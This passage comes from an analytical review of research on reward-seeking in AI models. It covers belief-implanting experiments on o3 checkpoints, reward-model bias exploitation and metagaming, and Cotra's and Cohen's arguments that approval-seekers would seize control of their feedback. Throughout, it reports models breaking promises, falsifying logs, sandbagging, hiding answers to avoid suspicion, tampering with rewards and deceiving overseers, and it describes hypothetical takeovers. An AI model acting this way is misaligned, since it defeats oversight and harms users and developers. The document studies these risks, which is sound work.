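If comprehensions appear 80% of the time when the grader likes them and 30% when the grader dislikes them, the gap is 50 points. A habit-driven model has a gap near zero because it writes about the same code either way. A model that follows its users has a negative gap.

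The measure works only if the trial also describes the opposing authority. In early trials that described only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

It would be much easier to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model probably wouldn't believe that OpenAI's executives insist on for-loops. A model that cares about graders may also recognize the test and try to work out what the tester wants. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that, and a prompt-based test would have counted this as loyalty to users. Training the belief into the model leaves nothing suspicious in the prompt, and the researchers found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned this way. They aren't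 sure the method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice the implanted belief.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. The user-pleasing version did worse, siding slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader. The result makes small gaps hard to interpret.

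### Promises made by o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. They came from the capability-focused part of OpenAI's o3 training, before any safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, such as users against the leadership. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents about authorities, those gaps should have grown too.

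The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma. Ten of the 14 sets placed the coding inside an alignment test, such as a decision about falsifying a compliance report, and the researchers measured only the code's style. They included these sets because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average rise may therefore overstate how much models would follow the grader on routine coding tasks.

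The earlier test involved quotation marks, which are harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. A model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

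| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column shows the odds of breaking the promise, $p/(1-p)$, under one belief divided by the odds under the other. For the coding styles, the researchers use the logarithm of this ratio, because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move. On either scale, the late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

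The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% rate afterward doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because so much text about honesty made promises more salient. Comparing one copy with the original model therefore mixes this effect with the grader's influence, which only the difference between the copies isolates.

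These results fit Cotra's prediction well. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced a high rate in both copies, and a model attached to its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The results fit simple versions of shard theory less well, because the new belief changed the model's behavior even though it came from documents, with no new reward attached. A defender could say that "what the grader wants" had become one of the model's learned values, which the theory allows, but in these settings that version predicts nearly the same behavior as Cotra's argument.

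Turner's view is harder to assess from these results. The copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty nearly always kept its promise, even though this meant leaving unfinished a task that the leadership wanted done. That is close to the choice in Turner's test between getting reward and completing the task. But the promise was also a good reason to stop, and his test requires the preference to hold across diverse kinds of task. The model also did nothing to influence the reward signal itself.

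### From editing tests to reading the grader

A model that games tests may have learned only a specific trick, such as skipping difficult tests, rather than a general tendency to follow graders. If so, training it to cheat shouldn't change how it uses quotation marks.

Redwood Research supplied two models for testing this. It had trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming problems scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the unmodified models on the choice between comprehensions and loops, averaging over the three pairings with the grader. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

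The documents never mentioned editing tests. Practicing one way of cheating had made the models more responsive to an unrelated preference they attributed to the grader. Cotra's argument predicts this kind of spread. It is harder to explain if the models learned only a collection of narrow tricks, or if learned values stay close to the behavior that earned reward. But the difference between the two models shows that the spread is far from automatic. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents were also about OpenAI, which may have less influence on a model from another company.

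The 33 points also matter because gpt-oss-120b is a released model that had been through its developer's full training, while the o3 checkpoints had not. The released o3 had additional safety training, and the experiment doesn't measure how much grader-following remained afterward.

### Limits of the belief experiment

"The grader" in these documents is a program that scores code, whereas Cotra's main concern was human raters. When the grader and users disagreed in this experiment, a model that sided with the grader was ignoring the humans. The results are direct evidence about the automatically scored part of modern training, but only suggestive evidence about a model's attitude to human approval.

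The measure also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental approval-seeking, so it leaves open much of the dispute about what goals a model acquires. Richard Ngo found it plausible that models would pursue reward as a means to other goals, and every number in the table of promises is consistent with that view.

Most of the tasks were short, and the rise comes from a single training run. The researchers examined other explanations, such as later checkpoints reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. But they had to adjust the documents and the training procedure repeatedly to get reliable effects. If the method showed no gap in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model ignored its grader or just failed to apply the documents when writing its code.

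### A model taught its reward model's weaknesses

In an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used the same kind of documents to deliberately build a model that sought approval. They taught the model that reward models have certain odd biases, trained it to exploit some of them and to hide that it was doing so, then had teams of people try to discover its aim. The model also catered to biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

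Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write whole numbers with a decimal point. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without fitting a separate reward model. In each pair, the better response exploited more of the biases. They held out five biases by removing every example in which any of the five applied.

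After this training, the model exploited the held-out biases more often as well. It couldn't have learned this from rewards for those particular behaviors, because there weren't any. It had to combine something it had read about reward models with a general tendency to give them what they like. The researchers also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them, which suggests a shared mechanism. (The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't a clean "please the reward model" switch.)

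Although the researchers set out to create the disposition, the result shows that a language model can learn approval-seeking as a general rule and apply it to preferences it knows only from reading. Cotra's generalization step needs this to be possible. The result is also evidence against a strict form of the second reply, in which values attach only to the features that accompanied reward. A fact learned from text changed the model's behavior in situations where it had never been rewarded, which illustrates the top-down influence that one review of shard theory says the theory leaves out.

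It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The better response in each pair was better only because it exploited more biases, so training could not reward helpfulness instead. The researchers also produced examples using instructions that induced the model to cater to the biases. Turner's test excludes training of this kind. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained only on good examples, without the worse ones for comparison, the tendency generalized less well to the held-out biases. This finding does bear on ordinary training, because it shows that the training method can affect whether a model learns the general rule or only the examples.

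### Reasoning about watchers and scoreboards

The o3 checkpoints had already attracted attention for what they wrote in their reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya and published by OpenAI, examines reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. The paper calls this "metagaming", after tabletop game players who use knowledge their characters don't have. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if there are no such tests.

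Metagaming rose during o3's capability training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In some tests it rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 specifically said that the situation looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on any such tests.

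The rise in talk of being evaluated depended on incentives. In one test, a model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. Such talk increased a great deal over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

Cotra would expect all of this, but one finding complicates her explanation. The rate of successful cheating that the researchers observed across o3's training environments stayed very low during this period. Her premise about incentives relies on graders making mistakes, but the model was thinking more about graders while rarely benefiting from the kind of mistake she describes. This is likely because guessing what hidden tests check is useful even when the tests are good. If so, accurate grading would remove the reward for deceiving graders but not for modeling them.

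Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior. In a test where models can lie to a safety board about their answers to a survey, reasoning about oversight increased over training, but the rate of misbehavior ended close to where it began. Turner's explanations for why models talk about reward, such as loose language or patterns learned in pretraining, could still explain many individual transcripts. They explain the belief experiment less well, because actions also changed there.

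In tests that Højmark and colleagues aimed specifically at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions directed at the grader in 39 to 42%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's shorter account, describes a case in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should output an even number and returns 4.

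Did safety training remove the habit? Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the log test, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell with it. This could be real improvement, or the model may have stopped writing down its thoughts about metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell. In the test about scoring badly on purpose, misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. If Cotra's argument is right, a general strategy of modeling graders should survive training against particular misdeeds, because the model can revise its guess about what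 graders reward. Two of the three tests are consistent with that. But the differences between tests seem to fit the second reply better, which is that each kind of situation brings out its own learned tendencies.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable.

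### What system cards report

Several system cards, the reports companies publish with their models to describe how they tested them, now cover models' reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues list OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 among the sources that document such reasoning during training. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

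A case from the card for Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what Cotra feared. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the selective liar, who avoids lies that people are likely to catch. It is a single episode, but a model with a simple habit of collecting points would have submitted the perfect answers.

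Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 describes an experiment in which the company located internal representations of grader awareness and suppressed them while the model worked. Behavior that Anthropic believed graders encouraged became less common and the model's reward fell, so these representations do influence what the model does. However, the effects were mostly on style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior. The representations were also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. This is roughly what shard theory would predict, and it is a much milder result than the broken promises of the o3 checkpoints.

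The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports on a related question, how often awareness of being tested affects the model's choices. Investigators with access to the model's internals judged that it had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. Without knowing whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, a reader can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

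A small outside experiment suggests an answer for one kind of behavior, taking a forbidden shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to take one. Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

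Cotra would see the Fable 5.2 result as good behavior that depends on someone looking. But the added line might also have reminded a well-meaning but careless model of the rules. The test took only a couple of days and used one task with an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The contrast with Fable 5.1 is still useful, because a model that cheats equally often whether or not it knows it is being tested looks more like it is acting from habit.

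### Grader-following or an urge

Some people who work with these models daily think the habit explanation fits better. A contributor to the forum discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes* complains that Claude Opus works to make its results look successful. The contributor reports that Opus readily agrees that its users hate this, but that it is nearly impossible to get it to stop. The contributor argues that a model trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a dim judge into thinking the user was satisfied, should stop once it learned this, and concludes that Opus is acting on an overpowering urge. Someone who disagrees cites the belief experiment and asks what further evidence could persuade such a sceptic.

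Both could be right about the behavior they describe. The o3 checkpoints changed their code when their beliefs changed, which an urge wouldn't explain. Opus didn't change its behavior in response to what its users told it. But a user's complaint gives no information about the grader in training, so a model that cared only about that grader might ignore the complaint too. Distinguishing these explanations for Opus would take something like the two-copy experiment, with documents in which graders penalize work that only looks successful.

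A middle position is that models have different characters in different settings. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a direction in the internal activations of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes "a program will grade this" from "a person will evaluate this". Pushing the model along that direction changed how much it lied, cheated and chose violent actions in safety tests. The researchers take this as support for the view that reinforcement learning creates a well-behaved persona for alignment tests and a reward-hacking one for settings that resemble automatically graded training. This fits shard theory's claim that a model's motivations depend on context. But within the graded setting, the reward-hacking persona could be the kind of approval-seeker that Cotra describes.

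Anthropic deliberately produced something like an approval-maximizing agent by training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks, according to its August 2026 risk report. The model, Hacker-Opus, appears to do whatever it believes will score highly on the current episode, even when that is harmful, deceptive or clearly against the wishes of users and developers. It appears aligned when nothing suggests grading or when the well-behaved action also scores best. Anthropic thinks Carlsmith's category of terminal training-gaming describes the model reasonably well.

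Hacker-Opus is probably the best evidence of these results that rewarding cheating can produce something like a desire for approval. Anthropic assembled the hacks deliberately, so the result isn't a forecast of ordinary training. Anthropic also found no signs that the model cared about reward beyond the current episode. This matches Ngo's expectation that pursuing reward for its own sake was plausible within an episode but doubtful over the long term.

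The Hugging Face incident of 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models and data, bears on the question of motive, although it wasn't a planned experiment. The agents were attempting a hacking benchmark. Drawing on an analysis by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the forum post *hugging face incident hypothesis* argues that almost all of the agents' sustained deception was aimed at the model they expected to grade them. They forged records of their work and discussed manipulating the grader, while treating people mostly as obstacles. If this reading is correct, the agents were reasoning about how to get a favorable judgment, not just applying a fixed trick for passing tests. It would still be unclear whether they wanted the judgment for itself or as part of finishing the job they had been given.

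## Third premise: approval-seeking leads to control of the feedback

In her last step, Cotra claims that a model that wants approval will eventually stop leaving people in charge of giving it. Once the model is powerful enough, she argues, it can get more approval by taking over whatever determines its ratings than by pleasing the people who give them.

### Why pleasing people stops being enough

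Cotra argues that Magma can't give Alex the highest reward every time, because training works only if better results get higher rewards. People will also sometimes give less than the maximum by mistake. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could set all of them to the maximum and keep them there.

Trying to take control is risky, though. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and Alex averages $h$ by cooperating. A takeover succeeds with probability $p$ and brings a reward of 1 from then on. If it fails, Alex averages $f$ afterward. The attempt pays when

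$$p+(1-p)f>h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

If $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0, Alex needs better than a 90% chance of success, and if people treat it so well that $h$ rises to 0.99, it needs better than 99%. A well-treated Alex might therefore cooperate for a long time. Cotra expects the chance of success to pass any threshold eventually, because the copies of Alex become more capable while people understand less of what they do. Under the "racing forward" assumption, Magma doesn't try to stop this.

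In her view, a takeover would mean that Alex had successfully generalized what it practiced in the lab, which was getting high reward in unfamiliar circumstances. Larger models usually generalize more reliably, which helps with problems like racist output but would make this problem worse.

The calculation assumes that Alex values rewards it would collect long after finishing the current task, but a model trained on short, separate episodes may not value them.

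### The number, the people and their beliefs

Alex would need to seize different things depending on which event between the task and the update it cares about. If it cares about the recorded score, it could take the datacenter by force, edit the record and hold off anyone who tries to enter a low score. If it cares about particular people entering high scores, it could take them hostage and defend itself against their rescuers.

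If Alex cares about people believing that it is doing well, it could control everything they see. When Magma's staff ask for bug reports or logs, Alex could give them impressive records unrelated to what is happening in the datacenter. Cotra compares this to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that he lives on a television set. This is less far-fetched if Alex has already written almost all of the datacenter's code and designed most of its hardware. Alex could also change people's beliefs directly with drugs or brain surgery, or kill the people who are hardest to fool.

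Cotra concedes that some versions of "maximize reward" are harder to satisfy than others, and the hardest seems to be the one that depends on what people believe. An agent that wanted people's informed approval would gain nothing by drugging them. But training on faulty grades rewards whatever makes the grader give a high score, including false impressions, rather than informed approval specifically.

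Controlling developers' beliefs might also take the least force. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers an AI project in which earlier models have learned to make all their work look good, so the developers no longer know what is actually happening. Later models could then steer the project in any direction without open conflict.

### Other motives

Cotra claims that most other motives also lead to takeover. To support this, she compares the copies of Alex to an advanced alien species that Magma governs by reward and punishment. Magma decides which aliens survive and tries to change what they want, so leaving Magma in charge would serve few of the goals they might have.

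This is persuasive for motives that benefit from time, safety and resources, but less so for a habit such as writing long comments, which more resources wouldn't help. Redwood Research suspects that rote patterns like hardcoding the answers to faulty tests are less dangerous than a desire for reward, because they involve less ambition and may stop working outside the usual circumstances. So the claim that most motives lead to takeover applies to models that plan toward large goals. Cotra assumes that Alex can make such plans, but a model can have that ability without using it to serve every habit.

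### What a failed attempt teaches

If Alex tries to take control too early and Magma stops it, the obvious response is to give the attempt a large negative reward and train Alex against anything similar. This lowers $f$ in the formula.

| Average reward after a failed attempt ($f$) | Chance of success Alex needs if cooperating earns 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| −9 | 99% |
| −99 | 99.9% |

Punishment makes Alex wait for better odds but doesn't remove the incentive, because only failed attempts are punished. If a coup is fast enough to stop Magma's engineers from changing the rewards, nobody punishes it. Cotra expects visible misbehavior to fall dramatically in the meantime, and people could easily take this as proof that the training had worked.

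In the table, Alex is assumed to respond to punishment by recalculating its odds. Richard Ngo suggested that it might instead learn never to seize datacenters, even when the odds improve. Developers would find it hard to tell how it had responded, because they can't safely give a model a real chance to overthrow them, and a capable model may recognize a staged one. Cotra credits Paul Christiano with the example of a model that waits to attempt a takeover until someone factors an extremely large number. Developers couldn't practically do this just to make a test convincing, but someone will probably do it eventually.

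### A camera pointed at a box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a more formal version of the takeover step in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already warned in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to gain power so that it can interfere with its own reward. The 2022 paper explains how an agent would discover this reason. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

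Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so an agent that tried to raise the number on the box would be trying to improve the world.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has observed. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make sure the camera always reads a 1.

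Covering the camera once wouldn't be enough, since people would notice and shut the agent down. The agent would have to stop them from interfering, and even then it could always use more resources to protect the camera. In Cohen's comet example, an agent that could cut the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million would do so, using energy that people need for things like growing food.

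The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out considering the box hypothesis vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Experiments to tell the two apart are cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan for taking control exists, and it can find one.
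6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

A short calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 combine. Let $w$ be the probability the agent gives the camera hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step it would get by controlling the camera, $N$ the number of future rewards it cares about, and $c$ the reward it would lose by running the experiment. If the agent could take control after learning the result, the experiment is worth doing when $wgN>c$. With $w=0.1$, $g=0.1$ and $c=1$, the agent needs to care about more than 100 future rewards. With the same $g$ and $c$ but a one-in-a-billion probability for the camera hypothesis, it needs to care about more than 10 billion.

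Cotra's case for deception depended on graders making mistakes, but the box makes none. If Cohen is right, even perfect grading wouldn't protect anyone from a capable agent with a long horizon, because some physical process still has to carry the grade to the agent, and the agent could interfere with that process.

### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen doesn't think the assumptions hold for every agent. A chess program violates the third assumption, because the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one that includes planet Earth and a computer running a simulated game. He has also designed an agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

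The third assumption may be the easiest to attack. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could slightly change its hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the 'doesn't count' button." But he agreed that this makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and he would like people to investigate whether many such steps could make it too complicated for the agent to consider.

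Another suggestion was to tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen said he had seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence into a program that chooses actions as we intend, although he didn't call it impossible. Language models have weakened this objection, since they act on written instructions. However, they learned to do so partly from graded examples, so a model might have learned either to follow the instructions or to earn the grade.

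Cohen also answered Turner's objection that reward isn't what trained agents want. He imagined an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also doubted that an agent could far exceed any person's reward without trying to. This is a good argument about agents that have to discover their goals from feedback, but like Gwern's lever game, it applies less well to a language model, which usually gets its goal from a prompt.

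The interviewers also asked whether other AIs could keep a dangerous one in check. Cohen thinks an advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all the AIs forever, and he sees no reason for the others to refuse. Giving two equal agents opposite goals seems unstable to him. If they acted mainly by advising people, for example, the one that lost people's trust would lose most of its influence.

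He accepted the objection about time. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little reason to run experiments or take over the world, because either would take up too much of the time it cares about.

### Agents that tamper and then stop

Ngo offered Christiano four examples of reward-related goals that might not lead an agent to hold on to power:

- An agent wants the highest proportion of the possible reward. It rewrites the training algorithm to count only one step, gets a perfect score on that step and stops.
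- An agent wants to avoid low rewards on the particular computers that trained it. It destroys those computers and stops.
- An agent wants to impress the critic, the part of the system that evaluates it. It rewrites the critic to give only high scores and stops.
- An agent wants high reward for itself in this episode. It may seek power, but it never makes more copies of itself, and eventually it loses coherence.

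Ngo didn't consider any of these especially likely. They illustrate his doubt that a model that earns reward by doing tasks would go on to take control of the training setup.

Christiano replied that in each example the agent still grabs power and does something bad, even if it doesn't care about keeping the power. His worry that further training would then produce agents that do keep it also applies here. But he saw some hope, because AIs could plausibly grab power in ways that aren't catastrophic, which would give people a chance to correct course. He warned that no particular trap guarantees such a chance, since developers can't assume that an offer of high reward will tempt the system.

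The four agents would do much less damage than Cohen's. Cohen's agent needs lasting control because it wants a long series of future rewards. The one among the four that wants a single perfect step has nothing to protect afterward, so it would not need to defend against comets.

### How long an episode lasts

Cotra writes that Alex could keep its rewards high indefinitely, but in the lab it trains only for reward within an episode. She admits it isn't clear exactly what maximizing reward would mean after deployment, but she thinks any plausible version would be bad for people.

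If a model maximizes reward only within the current episode, a takeover has to increase its total reward before the episode ends. Suppose an episode has $N$ steps and a takeover takes $k$ of them, during which the model gets no reward. Let $h$ be the reward per step without a takeover, as a fraction of the reward per step after one. Even if success is certain, the takeover increases total reward only when $N-k>hN$, or $k<(1-h)N$. With $h=0.9$, it has to take less than a tenth of the episode, so a takeover that needs 1,000 steps would increase total reward only in an episode longer than 10,000 steps.

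Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode may not match a single conversation or task. If developers reward a model separately for reporting its own mistakes, the report is its own episode, while many pieces of work judged together for a single reward are one episode. A model is unlikely to have time to overpower anyone if it gets its reward after building one training environment, but it might if it regards its whole deployment as one episode.

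Developers can limit a reward-seeker's opportunities to control its feedback by assigning smaller jobs. For example, "Improve the efficiency of pretraining with this small budget" gives it fewer opportunities than "advance the frontier of AI capabilities". Smaller assignments make it harder for models to work together efficiently, so a company may not want to divide the work this way until something goes wrong.

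Short episodes also protect less if a model's goals change while people are using it. Redwood Research thinks one copy might pick up a long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through shared memory files or message channels. A model that wants to maximize reward now has little reason to spread that goal, but many long-term goals are easier to achieve if more copies work toward them. A copy that wants only its own reward is also easy to bribe. A more ambitious AI could promise it reward in exchange for help, and the promise would be believable if the AIs seemed likely to win.

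Some people doubt that wanting reward on one episode could motivate a model to take over the world, and Redwood Research partly agrees, because the goal is so modest. But it thinks a very capable model might still find force more reliable than leaving its reward to unpredictable people during a chaotic period. It also thinks a smaller step is plausible, in which a model runs copies of itself on the company's computers without permission. The model would then have a reason to keep its developers from finding out.

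### Reward, return and influence

Redwood Research's broader category of fitness-seekers includes models that want something close to reward but would behave differently around a chance to take control.

| What the model wants | Could it gain from a takeover? | Would developers notice it early? |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode | Yes, if the episode is long enough or it cooperates with other episodes | Probably |
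| High return on the current action | Hardly, unless many actions cooperate | Probably, because it can't afford to wait either |
| Influence over what the deployed model does | Yes, because nobody could then replace it | Probably not, because it hides |

Return, $G_t$ in the policy-gradient formula, counts only rewards from the current step onward. Language models often receive just one reward, at the end of an episode. If that reward isn't discounted, every action in the episode has the same return, so a return-seeker and a reward-seeker behave identically. They can behave differently when developers score actions separately, for instance by adding a rating of how sensible each action looks. Redwood Research suggests that developers could do this deliberately during training and then drop the ratings in deployment. The model's actions would still work together on ordinary tasks, because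 the return for each would depend on the final score, but no action would be chosen for the sake of the others.

This sounds much safer, because taking over the world with one action is nearly impossible. Redwood Research doesn't find it very reassuring, since the actions might cooperate anyway. The difficulty resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a stranded traveler promises to pay a driver for a ride but has no selfish reason to pay once home. Likewise, the actions that ended up controlling the reward would gain nothing by sharing it with the earlier ones that had helped. But they would also lose almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to repay favors could be enough.

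An influence-seeker wants to be the model that does the work after release, and it will give up reward to get there. It differs from a schemer mainly in its time horizon, since a schemer wants power over the long term, perhaps for decades. This difference may disappear once developers have released the influence-seeker and stopped training it. It then has most of what it wanted in the near term, so any small concern for longer-term influence could start to dominate its choices.

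### Training against the visible kind

Reward-seekers should be fairly easy to catch at first, because the current episode is their only chance to get what they want and they may not care what happens to them afterward. A reward-seeker that is about to fail might blatantly try to change its score. It might also reveal itself in Redwood Research's honest test, a truthful offer of control over its own reward. An influence-seeker would refuse the offer to avoid detection.

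When developers discard models whose bad motives they can detect, models with undetected bad motives may make up a larger share of those left. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 30 have the intended motives, 60 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. Its tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the influence-seekers, and it discards every model it catches. Among the 46 that remain, the share with the intended motives has risen from 30% to 65%, but the share of influence-seekers has also risen, from 10% to 22%. If no candidate had the intended motives at the start, enough testing would leave only influence-seekers.

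Training against the test results is worse than discarding models, because it can hide a visible problem, for example by teaching a reward-seeker to distrust honest tests. Keeping the tests out of training only partly solves this, because developers may still change other parts of the training until the results look good, without knowing why they improved. Redwood Research describes three bad options for a company whose models keep turning out visibly misaligned: release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors. A company that isn't racing can do better by using the evidence to justify slower and more expensive methods.

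*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes Cotra's story as a ratchet that starts when an AI with fairly modest desires sometimes subverts its developers to get more of what it wants. The essay proposes satisfying those desires, which in the first formula raises $h$ toward 1, so that a takeover is worthwhile only if success is almost certain. Cotra says people can't always give the maximum because training needs a difference between good and bad results, but this doesn't apply to a model that has finished training. The remedy is speculative. Redwood Research warns that it might make models less useful, wouldn't work indefinitely as they become more capable, and could strengthen any existing long-term ambitions.

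### Experiments on tampering and its spread

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns mild ways of gaming its reward will go on to edit the reward function. They gradually nudged Claude toward more serious gaming, then gave it a chance to make such an edit. Accounts of the paper differ on how often it did. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reports 8 out of 33,000 trials and sees this as supporting his view.

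The experiment is old and used a model much less capable than current ones. It showed that the step from gaming to tampering was possible but very rare, even after training that encouraged it. Editing a file that holds a reward function is also far from trying to gain lasting control, which would require the model to keep people from changing the file back.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's real training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers couldn't tell how far this depended on Anthropic's private models and methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking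 in Non-Production RL* (2026).

They made a set of programming problems vulnerable to three cheats, and told the models about the cheats in one of two ways. Either the prompt described them and asked the model not to use them, or the model trained beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both gpt-oss models failed to. The results for the Olmo models after training on the documents were:

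| Model and run | Average misalignment over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on the framing test. Without it, the average for the first run would be about 2.4%. The researchers also trained models the same way with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned after learning to cheat than after this control training. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo model, because its control version had also become somewhat misaligned.

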